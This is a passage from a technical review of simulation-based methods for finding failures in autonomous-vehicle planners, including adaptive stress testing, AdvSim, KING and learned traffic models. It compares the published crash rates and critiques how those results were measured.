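Here *N* is the number of particles, *k* is close to 1 for neighbouring particles and close to 0 for distant ones, and ∇ⱼ is the slope with respect to *x*ⱼ. The first term, with strength τ, moves the particles towards higher predicted danger. The second, with strength β, pushes neighbouring particles apart. When Liang and colleagues set τ very high, the road users formed unrealistic clusters.

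A separate method steers the road users after the start, so Liang and colleagues could compare PtoP's starting positions with random ones while leaving the rest unchanged. They ran 400 scenarios on each of four maps and repeated this four times. On average, Apollo committed a violation in 22.8% of runs with PtoP's starting positions and 19.9% with random ones. Violations include collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still for too long. With four repeats, the difference was not statistically significant on two of the maps.

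Choosing the starting positions with a genetic algorithm gave a violation rate of 20.2%, about the same as random starts. Without its first step, which selects very different candidates, PtoP's rate dropped to 19.7%. SVGD therefore raised the violation rate only when the search also started from varied scenarios.

### Looking for conflicts first

*From Conflicts to Collisions* tackles the lack of variety more directly. It defines a *conflict* as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. Its first stage is a genetic algorithm that scores each scenario by its number of conflicts. If the ego vehicle and another car cross the same place up to 15 seconds apart, a mutation speeds the other car up or slows it down by 1 m/s to bring the arrivals closer together.

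After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and modifies individual conflicts. If the other car arrives first, a mutation makes it slow down, sometimes by as much as 6 m/s within a second. If the ego vehicle arrives first, the other car speeds up. The tool leaves out conflicts in which the other car follows the ego vehicle in the same lane, because the car behind would probably be to blame.

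On a straight road with two other cars, the tool found an average of 310 collisions in 1,600 runs, only slightly more than AV-Fuzzer's 302, but they were of 11 types, compared with AV-Fuzzer's 5. Without its first stage, the tool found 197 collisions of 7 types. When random changes also replaced the targeted ones, it found 123 collisions of 4 types.

The experiment was meant to count collisions that the ego vehicle caused, and its results also include some found by AV-Fuzzer. But when Huai and colleagues reran AV-Fuzzer on the same version of Apollo, they blamed the ego vehicle for none of the resulting collisions. The two groups evidently applied different standards of fault, so neither count is a reliable measure of planner errors.

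### How much better than random

An earlier version of scenoRITA provides one of the clearest comparisons with random search. Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *SCENORITA*, ran three versions of the tool for 12 hours per map. On average, the full version found 1,026 distinct violations, random generation found 826, and a genetic algorithm that could only exchange whole road users between scenarios found 831. Without a suitable encoding, evolution was therefore barely better than random generation.

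| Method | Budget | Guided search | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| scenoRITA, 2021 version | 12 hours per map | 386 distinct collisions | 264 |
| PAFOT | 100 generations, ten repeats | 81% of runs crash | 25% |
| Zhou's genetic algorithm | 11,000 runs | 13.5% of scenarios crash | 4.4% |
| Zhou's annealing method | 11,000 runs | 23.0% of scenarios crash | 4.4% |
| PtoP | 400 runs per map, four repeats | 22.8% of runs have a violation | 19.9% |
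| Two-stage conflict search | 1,600 runs | 310 collisions | 123, with random changes only |

The last comparison flatters the random side, because that version still kept the most dangerous scenarios and built on them.

The advantage over random testing ranges from about 15% to roughly fivefold, which is modest compared with the promise of finding one-in-a-million crashes. These experiments could not have shown a much larger advantage. In two of them, the vehicle already crashed in 4% to 25% of random runs, and at a crash rate of 4.4%, about 70 random runs give a 95% chance of at least one crash. A planner that rarely fails would be a better test of the search algorithms.

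The number of collisions found also depends on what counts as a collision. The 2021 version of scenoRITA counted every contact and found 386 distinct collisions per round of three maps. The 2023 version, which added a filter for fault, found 62 in five rounds of four maps. The number of road users and the version of Apollo also changed, among other things, but the filter probably explains much of the drop.

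Some reported crashes are caused by faults in the simulator. When Huai and colleagues reran another search tool, AutoFuzz, the simulator failed to send pedestrians' positions to Apollo, which then drove into them. That simulator has since been discontinued, which makes older results hard to check. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) puts five search methods and 12 driving systems on a common platform in CARLA, which should allow fairer comparisons. The other vehicles still follow predefined paths.

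### Hundreds of crashes from a few faults

A genetic algorithm produces near-copies by design. Once the search has found the crash at a gap of 28 m, it breeds cut-ins at 27 m, 26 m and 25 m, and the slow planner fails all of them for the same reason. A raw count of failures therefore makes a search that stays near its first success look more effective than one that moves on to look for a second fault.

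scenoRITA groups similar violations automatically, with a clustering method that joins records lying close together. For a collision, the records include the ego vehicle's position and speed, the side of the impact, and the other road user's type, size and speed. This reduced 5,617 violations to the 1,146 distinct ones. But a planner that makes the same mistake at ten junctions can still produce ten groups, because the position on the map is part of the record. The number of groups also depends on how close two records must be to count as one.

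Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, went further and looked for causes. In 20,635 tests of Apollo, they found 520 hazardous behaviours. They grouped these into 156 distinct cases using simulator data and Apollo's internal messages, then manually traced the cases to 15 root causes. When they patched four of the causes, the corresponding failures disappeared, which is much stronger evidence that failures share a cause than similar positions and speeds are.

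The duplicate crashes at 25 to 28 m are still useful after the analysis because they show how far the fault extends. Rerunning them shows whether a patch fixed the planner's slow reaction or only its response to one particular gap.

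## Searching moment by moment with reinforcement learning and gradients

A search that sets only a gap and a speed cannot make the other car in the cut-in brake briefly, speed up when the ego vehicle slows, and then brake again. For that, the algorithm has to choose what each simulated agent does at every time step. With the bicycle model, that takes 400 numbers per car for a 20-second run, so ten cars need 4,000. Even a single car that could only brake, hold its speed or accelerate at each of the 200 steps would have 3²⁰⁰ possible runs, a number with 96 digits.

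Evolutionary and Bayesian methods ignore the order of these numbers in time. *Reinforcement learning* uses that order. It learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward, and it can train a rule that picks the next action from the current situation, so the algorithm adjusts the rule instead of 4,000 separate numbers. Gradient methods use the equations of motion to calculate how a small change in each action would affect the outcome, then adjust all the actions at once.

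### The most likely path to a failure

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely way for a system to fail. Its developers first applied it to ACAS X, software that tells pilots how to avoid nearby aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that likelihood matters because a search that accepts any crash, however unlikely, can almost always find one, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment.

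The method needs a probability for everything the search controls, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. These are the *disturbances*. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, the search maximises

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

on condition that the run ends in a failure. Reinforcement learning adds up rewards and doesn't multiply them, so AST rewards each step with the logarithm of its probability. The run with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product.

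The simulator has to offer three functions:

- *Initialize* returns all road users to their starting positions.
- *Step* applies the chosen disturbances, lets the planner respond, and reports how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure has occurred.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run is over, either because of a failure or because time has run out.

The planner remains a black box throughout.

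### What one step costs

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. Their reward has three cases:

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time runs out without a collision
- −log(1 + *M*) at every other step

*M* is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an action lies from the average action. For a single number, it is the distance from the average in standard deviations. For several independent numbers, it is the square root of the sum of those distances squared. Suppose a pedestrian's forward and sideways accelerations are each two standard deviations from their averages, and one sensor error is one standard deviation from its average. Then *M* = √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, and the penalty for the step is log 4 ≈ 1.39.

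These penalties are much smaller than the 10,000 penalty for missing. Even if every action in a 100-step run lay at a distance of 1,000, they would total only 691. So any collision scores better than any miss, and the step penalties only affect which collision scores best. The distance term helps guide the search before it finds its first collision, as the graded danger score did in the cut-in.

However, log(1 + *M*) is only a proxy for likelihood. In a normal distribution, the log-likelihood falls by *M*²/2, so the two measures can rank a pair of runs in opposite orders.

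| Pedestrian's actions | Penalty log(1 + *M*) | Penalty *M* | Exact penalty *M*²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at distance 3 | 1.39 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Three steps at distance 1 | 2.08 | 3 | 1.5 |

Under the normal distribution, the three small deviations are e³ ≈ 20 times as likely as the single large one. The crosswalk reward nevertheless scores the large one higher, so it favours pedestrians who make a few violent movements. Some later versions use plain *M*, which scores the two runs equally. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a step reward proportional to the logarithm of the probability, which avoids the problem.

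### Two ways to search

*Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree in which each branch is a choice of disturbances for one time step. It repeats four steps.

1. Starting from the root, it follows the branch with the highest *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*). Here *Q* is the average total reward of the runs through that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the fork, *n* is the number of visits to the branch, and *c* sets how much the algorithm explores.
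2. If a fork has few branches for its number of visits, the algorithm adds a new random branch.
3. On leaving the known part of the tree, it adds one new fork and completes the run with random disturbances.
4. It updates *Q* for every branch it used.

Suppose the algorithm has visited a fork 100 times and *c* is 10. One branch has 60 visits and an average reward of −50, so its score is −47.2. Another has only 5 visits and an average of −55, but its larger exploration bonus raises its score to −45.4. The algorithm therefore tries the second branch next, although its results so far are worse.

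Each branch stores a *seed*, a number that fixes the output of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the same run, so the algorithm can return to any fork without access to the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues needed this because they received ACAS X as a compiled program with hidden memory. But a single seed determines all the random numbers in a step, so the algorithm cannot adjust one pedestrian's acceleration while leaving the other pedestrian and the sensor errors unchanged.

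The other solver, *deep reinforcement learning*, trains a neural network that takes in the position and speed of each pedestrian relative to the car and outputs an average value for each disturbance. The solver then samples the actual disturbances around these averages. After each batch of runs, training makes actions that did better than expected more likely, while limiting how much the network can change in one update.

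### The crosswalk experiment

Koren and colleagues tested a car controlled by a modified IDM with a desired speed of 11.17 m/s (25 mph). The model treats the nearest pedestrian on the road as the car ahead and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. They chose this unsafe model to see whether the method would expose it.

The pedestrians walk at about 1.4 m/s. Their random accelerations average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s² sideways and 0.1 m/s² forwards. The search also adds errors to the car's measurements of each pedestrian's position and speed. Together, the accelerations and errors make six numbers per pedestrian per step, or 600 for one pedestrian over 100 steps.

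There were three starting situations. The first had one pedestrian 2 m from the centre of the car's lane, and the second had one pedestrian 4 m away. The third had two pedestrians approaching from opposite sides, 2 m and 5 m away.

| Situation | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
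| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means a more likely collision, as measured by the step penalty. Much of the gap in reward between the tree search and the network comes from sensor errors. The best runs contain almost none, but the tree search could not set them to zero, and hundreds of small errors add up. Without them, the tree search's reward in the first situation would have been −71, not far from the network's −62.

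Koren and colleagues conclude that the network needs less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search. Their figures support this for the first and third situations but not for the second, where the share is 43%. These percentages rest on multiplying the average number of steps in a tree search by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to find a collision in the three situations. Compared with a single search, the network needed one-sixth and one-sixteenth as many steps in the first and third situations, but 43 times as many in the second, which was the easy one.

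The easy situation was also the most useful. A pedestrian who starts 4 m away and keeps walking gets hit because the car doesn't react until the person is on the road. The total penalty of 1.7 is no more than that of a single step at a distance of 4.5. Koren and colleagues blame the car here and suggest extending its sensing range beyond the kerb. In the other two situations, a pedestrian turns towards the car, and they blame the pedestrian.

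Developers usually want to test more than three starting situations, but this solver needed a new network for each one. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained one network for a range of starting positions and speeds. Its inputs are the starting situation and its own previous action, and it stores information about earlier steps internally, so it no longer needs the simulator's state as an input.

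Halving the range of each of five starting values gave 32 regions. The new network found collisions in all 32 when it could choose starting points within each region. When it had to start at the centre of each region, it found collisions in 25, compared with 29 for the older network and 21 for tree search. Its best collision had a penalty of 92, while the best from the other methods had 126. That collision did not start at the centre of a region, so a coarse grid would have missed it.

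### Likely under which model?

AST's "most likely" collision is the most likely one under the assumed pedestrian model. In the crosswalk experiment, a sideways acceleration of 0.1 m/s² is ten standard deviations from the average. The model makes it e^(−50) times as likely as no acceleration, or about 1 in 5 × 10²¹, although it changes a person's sideways speed by only 10 cm/s over a second. The paper also describes its two values for the spread as entries of a covariance matrix, which would make them variances. On that reading, the same acceleration is one standard deviation from the average and 0.6 times as likely as none. Anyone who repeats the experiment needs to settle which is meant, because it can change which collision ranks as most likely.

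Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian's movements could depend on the car's position and on whether the person is paying attention. They leave a more realistic model for later work.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that it can get stuck at a local one. The limit also applies only to individual runs, not to kinds of failure. Suppose one crash has a probability of one in a million, while another kind of crash has 10,000 variants with a probability of one in 100 million each. The search returns the first, even though the second kind is 100 times as likely overall. Estimating a crash rate requires other methods, some of which also use reinforcement learning.

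### Pedestrians who walk into the car

Two of the three crosswalk crashes were the pedestrian's fault, and this turned out to be a general weakness of the plain reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tested that reward with two cars and two pedestrians, and counted a failure whenever road users came within 0.5 m of each other. In all 25 failures the search found, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to the car.

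They tried two changes to the reward, in separate experiments. One adds a bonus for failures that differ from those already found. To measure dissimilarity, they divide each road user's path into the same number of segments, take the centre of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres. Two parallel paths 2 m apart therefore have a dissimilarity of 2 m.

| Type of failure | Plain reward | With the bonus for dissimilarity |
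|---|---|---|
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible faults in the driving. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, because the bonus rewards differences in path rather than cause. For example, a pedestrian who walks into the left side of a stopped car and one who walks into the right side count as dissimilar.

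The other change accounts for fault by using the RSS rules to classify the car's response at every step as proper or improper. A collision counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a threshold. Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs from each trained search with a single pedestrian. With the plain reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the RSS reward, every collision included some improper steps, and in most of them the car responded improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

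In a typical collision under the plain reward, a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car. In the RSS example, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian directly in front of it because of errors in its sensor readings. The second collision is more relevant, but it reveals a weakness only if real sensors make errors that large.

For runs without an accepted failure, the published RSS formula subtracts the share of improper steps from the reward. This would steer the search towards proper driving, the opposite of what the text describes, so a developer implementing the formula would need to reverse that term's sign.

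AST is harder to use when nobody can supply a probability for each action. If eight surrounding cars each choose between five manoeuvres, there are 390,625 combinations per step, and the choices depend on one another. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) replaces likelihood with the score of a network trained on people's labels of simulated situations as dangerous or not. In one motorway set-up, the median share of improper responses in the failures was 32%, compared with 21% for a simple distance reward. The failures contain worse driving, but the reward no longer favours likely behaviour.

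### A truck planner that random testing could not crash

For years, researchers had tested AST mostly on simple driving models that crash easily. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics. In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the search controls only the error in the truck's estimate of the car's position. In random tests, the IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner had no crashes in 2,000 runs.

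After 1,000 training runs, AST made the planner crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs. Random testing found no crashes, so this is much stronger evidence for guided search than most of the previous section's comparisons with random testing.

However, AST's crashes followed similar patterns, and a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, found far more likely ones. It trains a generative network on sequences of sensor errors, keeps the 30% of its samples that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains on those. It crashed the truck in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but the average log-probability of its crashes was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for AST. The comparison is rough because the crashes happen at different times, but the gap corresponds to a factor of e^1,379 in likelihood, so AST had not come close to the most likely failure.

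The penalty for missing a collision probably contributes to this. When Warner and colleagues raised it from 1,000 to 10,000 in a series of shorter trials, the crash rate rose from 72% to 96%, but the average log-probability fell from −2,124 to −5,360. Developers who want more plausible failures may therefore have to accept finding fewer failures overall.

The second method produced nine crashes. Warner and colleagues classify four of these as unavoidable, because stopping would have required more than the truck's maximum braking of 7 m/s². But on average, the required braking did not exceed that limit until 0.23 s before impact. Full braking slightly earlier would have prevented the crash, so the truck may also have reacted too late or misjudged the car's position in these four cases.

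### AdvSim: changing recorded traffic

Whereas AST starts from a model of random behaviour, another group of methods starts from a recorded or simulated drive and alters the other vehicles' paths until the ego vehicle crashes. *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) does this with recordings from North American cities. The search changes a vehicle's starting state, acceleration and rate of turning, and a bicycle model turns these into a path that a car could drive. The program also updates the ego vehicle's laser scanner data to match the new paths, so a changed path can hide a pedestrian behind a bus.

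The altered vehicle is not allowed to hit other road users or cross the human driver's original path, so the ego vehicle still has at least one collision-free path. Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems, and the average collision rate rose from 13.9% in the original scenarios to 32.8% in the altered ones.

In these tests, each system saw one second of data and made a five-second plan. The ego vehicle followed that plan to the end, so the tests were not closed-loop. A real planner updates its plan several times a second, so it could have corrected some of the mistakes that led to collisions.

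Bayesian optimisation was the most efficient of five search methods. On the driving system P3, it raised the collision rate from 8.5% to 28.5% with 75 trials per scenario, while a genetic algorithm reached only 23.3% with 1,600 trials. The scenarios did not transfer well between systems: those found by attacking the other three systems made P3 collide in 7% to 14% of cases, compared with 32.0% for scenarios designed against P3 itself. Reusing old failure scenarios therefore can't replace a new search when the planner changes.

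### KING: following the gradient

AdvSim has to try a change to find out whether it helps. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) uses the bicycle model to calculate which changes would help. Suppose the other car has cut in ahead of the ego vehicle, and the search is meant to make the gap after three seconds as small as possible. At four steps per second, the search must choose 12 accelerations for the car. Braking 1 m/s² harder in the first step lowers the car's speed by 0.25 m/s for the remaining 11 steps, so it ends up 0.69 m further back. The same change in the sixth step moves it back by 0.38 m, and in the last step it doesn't affect the car's position within the three seconds.

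These slopes make up the *gradient*, and one backward calculation through the equations gives all of them. Varying the accelerations one at a time would need 12 extra runs. With four cars, 20 seconds and two controls per car, that method would need 640 extra runs.

The search follows the gradient of an objective that combines the ego vehicle's distance to the nearest other car with penalties for leaving the road and for collisions between the other cars. After each change to the traffic, it simulates the whole run again, and the planner reacts to the change.

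The gradient doesn't account for this reaction. If the car ahead brakes, the planner will probably brake too, so the gap will shrink by less than the gradient predicts. An exact gradient would have to pass through the planner and the program that generates its sensor input. Hanselmann and colleagues omit that part, which makes each update faster and lets the method work with simulators that cannot calculate such gradients.

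The comparison used 80 routes with one, two and four other cars, and each search had three minutes of computing time. A search counted as successful only if the ego vehicle collided and the other cars stayed on the road without hitting one another.

| Method | Searches that succeeded | Average computing time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| KING | 82.5% | 7.8 s |
| KING with the exact gradient | 79.2% | 14.1 s |
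| CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm | 68.3% | 8.2 s |
| Random search | 66.7% | 9.7 s |
| Bayesian optimisation | 65.0% | 14.3 s |

KING succeeded about a fifth more often than the best black-box method. Each iteration took longer, so it was not much faster overall. It was clearly faster with four cars, reaching a 50% success rate in 6.4 s compared with 9.4 s for CMA-ES, but with one car, random search was slightly faster.

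Random search also came within two percentage points of the best black-box method, which suggests that this planner was easy to crash. The exact gradient may be more useful with a better planner, as Hanselmann and colleagues suspect, because the ego vehicle's reactions then determine more of the outcomes.

The raw success rates of AdvSim and KING are not comparable, because the two studies tested different driving systems and only KING's simulation was closed-loop. Bayesian optimisation allows a fairer comparison, because it was AdvSim's main search method and Hanselmann and colleagues also ran it on KING's routes, using AdvSim's way of describing paths. It was the best method in one study and worse than random search in the other, so one benchmark is not enough for a developer to choose an algorithm.

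A rule-based driver could avoid the crash in most of KING's scenarios with four cars, but it found no way to do so in about 20% of them. This driver had information about the other cars that a real planner would not have, so a real planner may be unable to avoid some of the crashes that the rule-based driver could.

### Retraining on the failures

Both groups then used the failures as training data. Wang and colleagues retrained P3 on altered scenarios, with the human driver's original path as the correct answer. Its collision rate fell from 32.0% to 17.7% in altered scenarios and from 8.5% to 7.3% in the original ones. Training on difficult recorded scenarios alone had already reduced the rate in altered scenarios to 21.1%, so the search accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

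Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 solvable failures, kept a fifth for testing, and trained the planner to imitate the rule-based driver on the rest. They also tested it on 82 dense junction routes with hand-written hazards.

| Additional training | Collisions in unseen KING scenarios | Collisions on junction routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 57.1% | 19.5% |
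| KING scenarios only | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

The original planner's collision rate is 100% by construction, because the set contains only scenarios in which it had already crashed. More training on ordinary traffic cut the rate to 57.1% without teaching the planner anything about dangerous situations. The other cars in these scenarios follow fixed paths, so a planner that arrives half a second later may avoid the collision by luck. The fairer baseline is therefore 57.1%, and training on KING's scenarios halved that rate.

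The junction routes provide better evidence, since KING did not generate them. Training on both kinds of data cut the number of these routes with collisions from about 14 to 7. The planner trained on KING scenarios alone had even fewer collisions but completed slightly less of its routes, which may mean it became too cautious.

### What has changed since KING

Newer methods have replaced both KING's search and the planners it tested. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) traces the development from KING to methods that search and retrain in a closed loop. According to the paper, all of these methods face the same problem, because searching only for danger produces unrealistic behaviour, while strict realism constraints make crashes harder to find. Many newer tools use learned traffic models to manage this trade-off, but they still include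 physical constraints. *RiskFlow* (2026), for example, moves its vehicles with a model of vehicle dynamics and penalises them for leaving the road.

KING and AdvSim change what the other vehicles do after a scenario starts, which has little effect if none are near the ego vehicle. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, found that the ego vehicle never moves in 20% of the recordings in a large Waymo dataset, and that 30% start with no other road user within 10 m. Their tool, AdvScene, instead uses reinforcement learning to choose another vehicle's starting position, speed and destination, and leaves the driving to an existing traffic model.

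AdvScene's reward is meant to avoid the useless collisions that AST kept finding. A collision earns 1 if the ego vehicle is at fault and 0 if someone else is, while a low TTC earns between 0.40 and 0.85. AdvScene also rejects any collision within the first second, but its test for fault is crude. It counts the ego vehicle as at fault if the vehicle is moving faster than 0.5 m/s and hits something with its front. If a car appears 9 m ahead at a closing speed of 8 m/s, even the reference driver from the cut-in examples hits it after 1.2 seconds. AdvScene would count this unavoidable crash as the ego vehicle's fault.

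Later work also approximates the part of the gradient that KING left out. For a planner that drives from camera images, the exact gradient would have to pass through the program that renders the video, which would take too much computation. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) avoids this by using a stand-in that keeps the planner's decision-making network but feeds it the exact positions of other road users. The search can then take the planner's reactions into account. Retraining two planners on just 50 of the resulting scenes each roughly halved their closed-loop collision rates.

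The stand-in always receives the correct positions, so it cannot reveal crashes caused by the cameras missing something. This matters little for one of the planners, DiffusionDrive, on the benchmark used, because it had reliably detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions.

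## How the traffic model changes the verdict on a planner

Each search described so far used one traffic model, so its crash count includes both crashes caused by the planner's faults and crashes caused by the simulated agents' odd behavior. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the planner and the starting scenes fixed and changing only the traffic model. Two groups did this in October and November 2025 with nuPlan, a public benchmark and simulator with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A nuPlan run lasts 15 seconds, and the other cars either repeat their recorded movements or follow the IDM.

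*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) added a learned traffic model named SMART. It works much like a language model, but its vocabulary is 1,024 short movements instead of words. Every half second, it predicts each vehicle's next movement from the map and the last second of traffic. Unlike the IDM, it accounts for cars in neighbouring lanes.

nuPlan gives each run a score from 0 to 100 for progress, TTC and comfort. The score drops to zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the drivable area.

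### Thirteen planners and a replayed human

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners and, for comparison, a replay of the recorded human's trajectory. Six planners are neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. Four combine a network with hand-written rules, two use only rules, and one, CaRL, learned by reinforcement learning. Nearly all of them scored lower among SMART agents than among IDM agents.

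| Group | Average change, 1,090 ordinary scenarios | Average change, 280 hard scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (6 planners) | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Hybrid (4) | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Rules only (2) | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| CaRL | −3 | −3 |
| Replayed human | −4 | −5 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that rules keep a planner stable in simple traffic but work poorly when it has to negotiate. The rules-only group has just two planners, too few to support this conclusion. One uses the IDM to drive the ego vehicle, and it lost no points in the ordinary scenarios and 7 in the hard ones. The other, the much stronger PDM-Closed, lost more in the ordinary scenarios (4 points) than in the hard ones (2 points).

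The ranking also changed less than the scores. Of the 78 pairs among the 13 planners, only one swapped places in the ordinary scenarios and two in the hard ones, based on the published whole-number scores. A developer choosing between these planners would have made nearly the same choice with either traffic model.

A developer assessing a planner's safety would notice a larger difference. TTC, progress, comfort and collisions caused by the ego vehicle worsened most, while staying on the road and keeping to the speed limit hardly changed. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute this to IDM agents leaving large gaps and yielding early, which makes them easier to drive among.

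### Lane changes in dense traffic

The traffic model mattered far more in 30 lane-change scenarios from interPlan, a benchmark that adds vehicles to recorded scenes. Ten scenarios have light traffic, ten medium and ten dense. The table lists the average scores of six planners, first when driving among IDM agents and then among SMART agents.

| Planner | Light | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTPP (hybrid) | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
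| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| GameFormer (hybrid) | 16 → 30 | 47 → 47 | 28 → 37 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| IDM planner (rules) | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |

In dense traffic, DTPP ranked second of the 13 planners with IDM agents but ninth with SMART agents. CaRL's score fell by more than half when SMART agents replaced IDM agents, possibly because it was trained with IDM agents.

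Each density has only ten scenarios, so one run that goes from 100 to 0 moves the average by 10 points. DTPP's fall of 49 points means at least five of its ten runs got worse. GameFormer's gain of 9 points could come from a single run. CaRL's scores among IDM agents also look noisy, since it did much better in dense than in medium traffic.

In dense traffic with SMART agents, the two planners at the bottom of the table scored highest, although PDM-Hybrid tied with PDM-Closed. But PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, as Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Driving is a Game*. Hagedorn and colleagues say that a safe lane change was often impossible at this density, so staying in lane may have been the right decision. However, a planner that never attempts a lane change gets the same credit for staying in lane as one that assesses the gap and decides against it, so the test falsely accepts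 the planner that never attempts one.

### Why some scores rose

In light traffic, five of the 13 planners scored 6 to 14 points higher when SMART replaced the IDM. Among the ordinary scenarios, scores for lane changes and turns also rose, or fell less than in other situations.

A SMART agent can make room while the ego vehicle is still changing lanes, whereas an IDM agent responds only once the ego vehicle is in its lane. The worst combination is the IDM planner among IDM agents, because neither the planner nor the agents respond to cars in the next lane until those cars are directly ahead. Switching the agents to SMART raised the IDM planner's score by up to 12% in some types of scenario.

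A planner can do well merely because its assumptions match the simulator's. Distelzweig and colleagues compared two planners that choose from the same set of possible trajectories. SPDM assumes that other cars hold their speed and direction, while BIBeR, their own planner, estimates how other drivers will respond to the ego vehicle. In the 30 lane-change scenarios, SPDM scored higher among IDM agents (84.07 to 81.17), but BIBeR scored higher among SMART agents (70.03 to 63.40). Distelzweig and colleagues note that the motion of IDM agents is close to a constant-velocity prediction, which favours SPDM.

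If SMART really is closer to human traffic, this result shows how a developer could pick the wrong planner. It is not independent confirmation, though, because Distelzweig also worked on the SMART study, which used the same 30 scenarios.

### How lifelike is SMART?

Hagedorn and colleagues support that assumption mainly with the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition for traffic models. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the original version works.

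1. The traffic model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times.
2. For each road user, the scoring program measures nine things in these runs, such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. It makes a histogram of each.
3. It looks up how probable the recorded value is in that histogram at every time step, and takes the geometric mean of these probabilities.
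4. It combines the nine results in a weighted average, in which collisions and road departures count double.

If *p*ₜ is the probability of the recorded value at step *t*, and there are *T* valid steps, the result for one measurement is

*m* = exp[(1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ].

If a recorded car spends half its time in a speed band that contains 40% of the simulated speeds and the other half in a band that contains 10%, its speed score is √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2. Even a perfect copy doesn't score 1, because the histogram ignores the order of events. A car that spends half its time in each of two bands scores only 0.5 against its own histogram. In the 2023 competition, replaying the recording scored 0.722, the best entry 0.645 and constant-velocity agents 0.287.

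Waymo has since changed the formula, so scores from different years are not comparable. According to Waymo's *sim agents* page for 2024, the 2024 version used smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, and the 2025 version added traffic-light violations. *TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reached 0.7852 under the 2025 rules with a variant of SMART.

Hagedorn and colleagues score SMART at 0.76 for realism and the IDM at 0.62. Both models score 0.48 on the movement of individual vehicles. SMART scores higher on interactions (0.80 against 0.72) and on keeping to the road (0.86 against 0.56).

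But these figures come from two different competitions. SMART's figure is from the 2024 Sim Agents Challenge. Hagedorn and colleagues took the IDM's from *UniTSG* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which lists an IDM entry at 0.6185 in the 2025 Scenario Generation Challenge. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page, entrants in that challenge must also generate the starting positions of all the other road users, and the scoring pools road users instead of judging each one separately.

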